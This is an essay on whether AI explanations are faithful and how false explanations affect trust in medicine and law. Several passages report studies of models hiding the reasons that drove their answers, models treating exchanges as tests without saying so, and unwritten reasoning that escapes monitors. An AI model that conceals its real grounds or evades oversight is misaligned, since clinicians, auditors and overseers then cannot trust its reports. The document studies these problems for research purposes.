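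A model's explanation may also omit reasoning that shaped its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests this by planting a reason in the model's own reasoning text, such as a reason not to name Einstein, and checking whether the model discloses it afterwards. The planted reasons shaped the models' answers, but the models did not disclose them.

### Removing the evidence a model cites

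Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the prompt ended with a wrong hint, the models chose the hinted option 74 to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two almost never did. This is strong evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, since the hint clearly drove most of the wrong answers.

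A further experiment tested whether the evidence a model cites affects its answer. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each supported by a short quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

Afolabi and colleagues add that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they take as a sign of reasoning made up after the fact. But the two rates they compare have different denominators. ChatGPT initially answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Going by the published figures, about 5% of removals among the 92 made a correct answer wrong, and about 33% among the 8 made a wrong answer correct. Across all 100 questions, that is nearly 5 answers harmed for every 3 improved, and overall accuracy fell by 2 points.

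*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models, five of them open-weight, on 150 questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues take as evidence that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts.

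A less troubling explanation is that exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a clue can contribute to an answer that would stay the same without it. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini's answer pointed to DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Deleting the facial features didn't change the answer, so the study counts them as a rationalisation. But the heart defect may have been enough without them, just as the pregnant woman's blood pressure might have pointed to preeclampsia without her headache.

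Some of the changed answers may also be noise. Bolla and colleagues had a model reword each question without altering its clinical content, and for three of the six models this changed the answer at least as often as deleting a cited concept did. OpenBioLLM-8B changed its answer after 51% of the rewordings and 28% of the deletions. Wrong answers tend to be less stable, so they could score as more "faithful" just because any edit to the question changes them. The hint experiments are better evidence because the hint lets us predict which option the model will switch to.

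### Reasoning that models don't write down

Written reasoning that isn't fully faithful can still help people monitor a model. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text, where a person or another model can check them for signs of trouble.

That protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning between written words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that frontier models can increasingly reason without written steps, or at least rely on them less, without losing capability. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measure how long a task models can complete without written reasoning. They warn that extensive unwritten reasoning would make it hard for monitors to understand a model's motives or catch dangerous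 plans. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* considers written reasoning valuable for oversight, but warns that some changes in how developers build models could sharply reduce that value.

Triage may be especially prone to unfaithful explanations. Sorting one short message is a small task that a strong model can probably do without writing out any reasoning. Any reasoning it does write may then play little part in the decision, so a mistaken explanation could accompany a correct urgency level for years without anyone noticing.

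### Heat maps over images

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Many heat-map methods start from gradients, which measure how much the answer's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. On a chest X-ray, the heat map might show a red patch over the lower left lung.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple test of these maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Plain gradient maps and a method called Grad-CAM did change. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM changed little, even with many layers randomised. They worked much like edge detectors, tracing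 the outlines of whatever was in the picture. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph looks convincing to a person even if the network has learned nothing about birds.

Later studies found similar problems with medical images. Nishanth Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and every method failed at least one of their tests. Five of the eight failed the random-weights test on the collapsed-lung images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images. Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared how well seven methods and radiologists located ten conditions. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did worse than the radiologists, especially on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

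But a faithful map can match a radiologist's outline poorly. If a network detects COVID-19 from a text marker at the edge of the film, a faithful map should highlight the marker, and it would score badly. A map that always highlighted the lungs would score better and hide the fault. The match with the outline is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness. Even a faithful map shows only which part of the image the network used, so a red patch over the lung could mean fluid or a quirk of the scanner.

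Researchers sometimes use a model's attention to draw similar maps over text. In the criminal cases, JeaniceK and colleagues regenerated individual sentences of the reasoning to see which could change the verdict. The correlation between a sentence's importance and the attention it received was only 0.23, so attention accounted for about 5% of the variation in importance. These were small tests, but they give little reason to trust that a highlighted contract clause is the basis for a legal assessment.

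All of these failures can happen by accident, but developers can also make some explanation methods conceal a model's real grounds.

### Turning activations into prose

Internal methods start from the model's own activations, which might seem to leave less room for invention. Natural language autoencoders show that there is still plenty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of features. Two modules, both adapted from the model under study, do the work:

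1. The verbaliser takes an activation, h, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both modules to reduce the error, L = ‖h − ĥ‖².

The error measures only how well the reconstructor can rebuild the numbers from the words. Training does not directly reward either module for a true or even readable description. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the reconstruction error and L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. The Anthropic autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

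The descriptions are readable largely because the two modules are trained on guesses from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, before the main training starts. Claude reads passages of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. So the descriptions sound plausible partly because the modules were first trained to imitate plausible guesses.

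The specific claims in natural language autoencoders' descriptions are often false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post on a follow-up experiment, reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme of a text were true, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. In one case, the text concerned Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. For a triage message, such a tool might correctly indicate a heart problem but invent the patient's medication.

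An auditor can catch that kind of error by rereading the message. Auditors most need claims about what the model was computing, but these are much harder to check, and the percentages above don't cover them.

The follow-up experiment shows why a good reconstruction is weak evidence of truth. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One started from Claude's honest guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had made false on purpose. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but only 7.6% of the first one's claims about the text were true, and 0.7% of the second one's. Training had lowered the first one's accuracy from 21%. The two reconstructed about equally well probably because the reconstructor relies mostly on the part of the description about the last token, which both versions tended to get right.

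Training did remove some false material. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting guess, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space and didn't help with reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate about its texts than either of the small autoencoders, despite a slightly lower reconstruction score.

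Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other means:

- **Training data.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the message mentioned vodka, and changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.
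- **Attribution graphs.** A rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends with 91" already active before the calculator ran.
- **Steering.** The descriptions suggested that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activation and steered the model with the difference. It then most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

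The method can also detect things that written reasoning leaves out. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 was treating the exchange as a test in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this possibility in its own text. The comparable rate in one sample of ordinary coding work was 4%, so the lowest of these results are weak evidence. But the measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. A hospital that relies on test scores would want to know whether the model was treating the exchanges as tests.

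Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them independently before fully trusting them. In an exercise with a model trained to have a hidden motive, automated auditors found the motive 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it. This makes the tool useful for generating hypotheses to test. It also uses a lot of compute, since each description takes about 500 tokens and describing every position in a 300-token patient message would take about 150,000.

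### Features without learning, and circuits without a single answer

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Thomas Heap and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders by training them on language models with random weights. It then used a language model to name the features and scored each name by how well it predicted which texts activated the feature. The scores were broadly similar to those for trained models.

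A network with random weights still carries information about its input from layer to layer, so one of its features can respond to "heart" even though the network has learned nothing about hearts. A good score for a feature's name therefore shows that the name fits a pattern in the texts, but not that training gave the model the concept. The same limit applies when medical experts predict a feature's behaviour from its name. Interventions give stronger evidence. When researchers suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preeclampsia features, the model switched to a rival diagnosis, which a network with random weights could hardly have done.

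Even for a trained network, more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, the parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. The researchers found many different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several incompatible interpretations.

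The logical function "A or B, but not both" shows how this can happen. One procedure for computing it checks that at least one of A and B is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether A is true without B, or B without A. They give the same output for every input, so testing a network's outputs can't show which one it uses. Examining the internal states of these networks often didn't settle the question either, because the researchers could match the same states to more than one procedure.

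How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict or adjust a network's behaviour may be content with any circuit that works. A hospital checking the grounds for a diagnosis has a harder problem. If one explanation attributes an urgent rating to the patient's symptoms and another attributes it to the time the message was sent, and both fit the evidence equally well, the hospital still doesn't know whether the assistant reached its answer on acceptable grounds. Méloux's networks were tiny, so larger ones may be more or less ambiguous.

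## How a convincing but false explanation undermines trust

A nurse can't tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, but she still has to decide how far to rely on the triage assistant's answer. Her trust is warranted if her reliance rises and falls with the assistant's reliability. She should rely on it more for the kinds of message it sorts well, less for the kinds it sorts badly, and less again if an update makes it worse. A nurse can fail this standard by being very trusting or very suspicious. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation researchers call relying on a system too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse", and false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

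A good explanation should bring the nurse's reliance closer to what the assistant deserves. The argument that a convincing but false one does the opposite runs as follows:

1. Readers treat a good explanation as evidence that the answer is correct.
2. A false explanation that sounds good can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one.
3. Such explanations therefore raise readers' confidence without making the answers any more accurate.
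4. Confident readers check less, so they miss errors that they would have caught if they had stayed in doubt.

Suppose a system is right 85% of the time and gives a convincing explanation with 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. A reader can't use these explanations to judge whether an answer is right. But suppose she believes that only 30% of wrong answers come with a convincing explanation. The table compares the actual results for 1,000 answers with the results she expects.

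| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-looking explanation, in reality | 765 | 135 | 85% |
| Sound-looking explanation, as she imagines it | 765 | 45 | 94% |
| No such explanation, in reality | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| No such explanation, as she imagines it | 85 | 105 | 45% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with a sound-looking explanation ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

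The prior odds are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. The true likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The reader instead uses 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 17 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

Suppose she checks an answer whenever she thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Without explanations, she would check all 1,000, since 15% are wrong. With explanations, she puts the chance of error at about 6% for 900 of the answers, so she skips them and misses the 135 errors they contain. She checks only the other 100, which are no more likely to be wrong than the ones she skipped.

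Steps 2 and 3 could fail in practice. Wrong answers might come with visibly worse explanations, such as ones with an invented fact that contradicts the patient's record. Step 3 also concerns the system's accuracy rather than the reader's, and a reader who trusts a good system too little will make better decisions if anything raises her confidence in it, even an explanation that carries no information.

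### Heat maps that revealed the fault

The best-known medical experiment used image models, not language models. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. They diagnosed two cases alone and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

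Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. So the study found no clear benefit, but it doesn't rule out that heat maps undo more than half of the damage.

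These heat maps were accurate. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, and its maps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to reject the prediction. The experiment is therefore evidence that even a true explanation may not help a reader who doesn't recognise what it means, which is a different problem from the one in the argument above.

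Heat maps added little in another test, which *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* ranks among the eight best-conducted studies in its review. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance.

### What readers do with written explanations

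Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which looks more dangerous than a coloured patch. The cleanest evidence comes from lay people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as the argument predicts. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so at least some bad explanations gave readers a useful warning.

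*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how explanations can improve decisions without helping people tell good advice from bad. In its two comparisons, adding explanations raised appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice) by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations also changed how often people followed advice by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Following advice more often improves decisions as long as the advice is usually right, but it would make them worse if the system's accuracy fell far enough.

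*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable medical result. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with scans, either alone or with output from GPT-4, a much older model than today's. The output was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

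Some of that advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the support made the most difference.

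Spitzer and colleagues think GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice its errors, but their figures give this little support. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with this reasoning, and 25 to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. The rate was much higher, at 63 to 80%, when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses. The figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from only four cases, so a modest benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

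Errors in the reasoning made almost no difference to whether radiologists accepted the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists in the step-by-step group accepted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was medically correct and 94.0% of the time if it wasn't. They apparently judged the diagnosis mostly by their own reading of the case. That partly protects a specialist from a false explanation, but a nurse who doesn't know the disease is less able to judge the case independently.

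Some positive results provide little evidence about false explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped clinicians, but all of the advice in the experiment was correct, so a persuasive explanation could only help.

### Wrong advice without any explanation

People can also trust a system too much when it explains nothing. This is usually called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contrary information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Of the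 next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training in AI doesn't remove the effect. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan took a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, then diagnosed six written cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Physicians offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice.

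The trial didn't vary the explanations either, so it can't show how much persuasive prose contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a signal meant to vary with the quality of the advice. Seventy-two physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The treatment group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic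 light. Still, a traffic light that gives no reasons may do more for warranted trust than a well-written explanation, provided it turns red more often when the answer is wrong.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations ought to be more useful than unsupported prose because readers can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone and then saw an answer from CORA, a system that runs on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

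The citations were informative. Based on the published percentages for the 192 questions that three physicians rated, a supportive citation accompanied about 85% of CORA's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.9. In the earlier 85% example, the explanations were useless and the ratio was 1, but the reader imagined it was 3. Someone who used CORA's citations well would have raised her estimate that CORA was right from 87.5% to 93%, not to near certainty.

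The physicians' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the answer:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row shows that when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians didn't reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence that would make the answer correct.

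But the researchers didn't vary the citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its citations more generously, so the ratings may partly result from the trust they seem to explain. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions. An experiment that randomly attached good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers would show how much of the effect comes from the citations.

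### Judges and lawyers

Few comparable experiments exist in law, and the main ones don't isolate the effect of an explanation on judges or practising lawyers. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field and found that most earlier work concerned risk scores in criminal courts. In the paper's own experiment with 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut task time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries made no difference.

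They also describe a small study of a tool that summarises legal complaints. Highlighting based on the model's attention cut the time two reviewers needed to check a summary from 148 seconds to 83, and the reviewers expressed more trust in the summaries. Faster checking is an improvement only if reviewers still catch the errors. The highlighting may have helped them find the relevant passages, but it may instead have given them unwarranted confidence, since attention was a poor guide to what mattered in the criminal cases discussed earlier.

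*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing explanations. Courts issue a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond, so nobody on the other side points out defects in the case. In the study, 66 law students checked debt-collection files against seven legal requirements, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant extracted quotations, software confirmed that each one appeared in the file, and the assistant then wrote its recommendation.

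Students with the assistant were 4.9 points more accurate and 26% faster. They caught 95% of inconsistencies between the original complaint and the later request for judgment, while students without it caught 58%. They caught slightly fewer defects on two other requirements, a difference of at most two cases. They apparently didn't just copy the assistant, since on the requirement about the date of the last payment they were right 88% of the time, compared with 86% for the assistant alone and 78% for unaided students. No group saw recommendations without quotations, so the study can't show how much the quotations contributed.

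In the largest experiment with real judges, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different combinations of training and access to an assistant called JudgeGPT. Districts where more judges had both access to the tool and training in it resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. These results are encouraging evidence that the tool is useful, but they don't show whether judges could recognise a bad answer. The training did move judges away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to check.

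Ease of checking may explain much of the difference between these results. Both *Trusting the Tool* and *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) cite a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easy enough to verify the answer. A lawyer can check in seconds whether a file contains the sentence "all staff use one password", but would need hours to check a statement that the plaintiff's precautions fell short of industry practice.

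However, an explanation can be easy to check without being faithful. If the trade-secret assistant quotes the password sentence correctly but bases its decision on the size of the defendant's law firm, the lawyer may stop looking for the real reason after confirming that the quotation is accurate.

### When someone discovers that the explanation was false

Discovering that an explanation is false can do further harm. Suppose a nurse learns that her AI assistant has been citing chest pain when it was really responding to the time of day, and she stops using it. If the assistant is right 85% of the time and she is right 75% of the time on her own, she will now make 250 errors in 1,000 messages instead of 150, even though the assistant is as accurate as before. She might also abandon other tools whose explanations are sound, because she can't tell them from the false ones.

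Some loss of confidence is healthy. Scientific American reports that misplaced trust in AI has led to dismissed legal appeals and fines for attorneys. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations more than once rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Finding fabrications may have taught them to check, but students who check more also find more fabrications.

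Consent based on a false explanation is hard to put right. Suppose a patient agrees to wait until morning because the clinic tells her that the assistant assessed her symptoms and found nothing urgent. If the assistant's urgency rating actually depended on when she wrote, she accepted a risk because of an assessment that never took place. Even if she comes to no harm, the clinic can't later give her the chance to refuse that risk.

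A false explanation can also mislead people who are investigating an error. For example, after the assistant gives a stroke patient's message low priority, the clinic reads in the explanation that the cause was the phrase "no sudden weakness" in the message. Engineers add training examples about sudden weakness, see better results on similar messages and close the case. If the actual cause was that the message arrived at eleven in the morning, the assistant may later give low priority to a heart attack reported during the day. Without an explanation, the engineers would at least have known that they still had to find the cause.

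### The "false hope" argument and the reply

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanation methods were unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and protection from bias that people wanted in decisions about individual patients. They recommended thorough validation of a model's performance as a more direct way to reach those goals. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues cautioned against requiring explanations that a second model constructs after the fact. They said such explanations give readers a false impression that they understand the system better, which they called "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*).

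The experiments since then support much of this, though Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists and the law students in California show that assistance with explanations can go well. The objection is also weaker for people who examine a system before it is used. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. A clinician with one X-ray and a few minutes may not know how to interpret a heat map that highlights the bones. An auditor can collect hundreds of such maps, suspect that the model is responding to age, and test this on patients of different ages with the same condition.

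Cinà, Röber and colleagues, in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some criticisms of explainable AI but argue that explanations are useful in clinical settings. Defenders often reply to critics that doctors rationalise too. A doctor may order a scan on a hunch and afterwards give textbook reasons, and hospitals don't conclude that doctors should stop explaining themselves. This is a fair objection to demanding perfect faithfulness from a machine. But colleagues can question the doctor and may know her record, and her habits affect only her own patients, whereas the same fault in a triage assistant would affect every clinic that uses it. The comparison therefore gives more reason to check doctors' explanations than to check the assistant's less.

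The other reply is that explanations can help patients understand advice. A patient who hears that chest pain with sweating can signal a heart attack knows why she should go to hospital and what to watch for next time. For that purpose, the explanation has to be medically true, but it doesn't have to describe the assistant's computation. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" in this sense, to mean an account of why an answer is correct rather than why the model gave it. This reply works as long as the clinic keeps the two kinds of explanation separate. It could label the text "medical reasons for this advice", have clinicians check that the reasons are true, and look elsewhere for evidence of what the assistant responded to.

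## The cause of an output and the reasons the law requires

Courts, like clinics, must distinguish the reasons for a decision from the evidence of what caused it. Courts must also follow rules about what the losing side is entitled to hear.

Suppose a court uses the trade-secret assistant and it finds for the defendant. The cause of that finding is whatever in the file and in the model's internal states produced it. Its justification is a set of facts and legal rules that would make it correct. For example, if the plaintiff took no reasonable steps to protect its information, the finding is justified regardless of its cause. Disclosure is what the court must tell the plaintiff, which may be much less than the cause or the justification.

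A correct account of what caused an output may include no legal reason for it. Suppose a trace runs from the letterhead of the defendant's large law firm to a finding against the plaintiff, and suppressing the internal states that represent the firm's size reverses the finding. The trace correctly identifies the cause, but no rule of trade-secret law depends on the size of a law firm. The finding may still be correct, since the plaintiff may have left its files open to the whole office.

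A sound justification can also be unrelated to the cause. Someone could give the same file to a lawyer, or to a second model, and ask for the best argument for the defendant. The lawyer would find the shared password and the visitors in the workshop, cite the rule on reasonable steps and write an argument that could survive an appeal, although none of it influenced the assistant. A good lawyer could probably argue well for the plaintiff too, so a good argument is weak evidence of how the assistant chose a side.

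Even if the trace included a legally relevant feature, like those Zhang and Ashley found for missing security measures, someone would still have to argue that one shared password falls short of reasonable steps.

### Where a sound argument is enough

The law requires a justification for most judgments. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court repeated a standard from an older case, under which a judge misuses the court's discretion by passing sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process". An appeal court compares the stated reasons with the record and the law. American appeal courts can also uphold a judgment on a ground that the trial judge never mentioned, if the record supports it.

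Government agencies face a stricter rule. Since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, US courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend it later on new grounds. But a court applying this rule doesn't normally ask whether the stated reasons were the ones that motivated the officials.

A trace adds little to this kind of review. If the assistant drafts an assessment and a judge checks the file, adopts the reasons and signs, the appeal court will review those reasons. The trace would be more useful to the judge before signing, because learning that the letterhead drove the draft is a good reason to read the file again without it.

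### Where the actual cause matters

Intentional discrimination is different, because a good reason is no defence if it wasn't the real one. American lawyers can reject some prospective jurors without explanation, but not because of race. In 1987, prosecutors in Georgia rejected all four remaining black candidates for the jury in Timothy Foster's murder trial. They gave reasons other than race, which the state courts accepted. Years later Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecution's notes, in which someone had highlighted the black candidates' names in green and marked them with a "B". In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the US Supreme Court concluded that race had been a substantial motive for rejecting two of them.

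A trace could serve the same purpose as those notes. If an assistant that screens benefit claims turned someone down, a trace from the claimant's race to the refusal, confirmed by intervention, would be direct evidence of the cause. It might not be enough in an American case about intent, because a court would have to decide whose purpose counts when nobody at the agency knew what the model was doing. EU law on direct discrimination doesn't require intent, so the same trace should count for more there. Proving indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without good justification, mainly requires comparing outcomes between groups.

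A litigant who accuses a judge of bias is also making a claim about cause. Courts often avoid settling that claim. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a West Virginia judge should have withdrawn from a coal company's appeal because the company's chief executive had spent about $3 million supporting the judge's election. The Court didn't need to find that the money had swayed him, because the risk of bias was serious enough.

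A register of interests works poorly for the trade-secret assistant. Its vendor may have financial interests, but a preference for large law firms would more likely come from the training data, and a register would not reveal it. Evidence of what the assistant responds to, whether from altered files or from a trace, would have to replace the register.

### Loomis and the secret formula

The Wisconsin case shows how hard it can be to prove an improper cause. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, but he denied involvement. His sentencing report included three scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and all three were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced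 him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of his scores without seeing how the formula weighted its inputs, and that the tool improperly used his gender.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It thought it was enough that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his criminal history in the report and dispute the scores. The two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender, because the formula was secret. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown by clear and convincing evidence, as the law required, that the judge "actually relied on gender".

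Access to the COMPAS formula would not necessarily have won Loomis his case. It might have settled how COMPAS used gender, but it would have explained only the scores, and a judge who had read them chose the sentence. The judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Nobody can test that claim by having the judge decide the case again without having seen the scores. If an AI system had proposed the sentence, a tester could have deleted the scores from the file, run the system again and compared the results.

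The ruling also limits how courts can use such scores. A judge can't use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must include warnings to judges that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups instead of individuals, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised doubts about its treatment of minority offenders.

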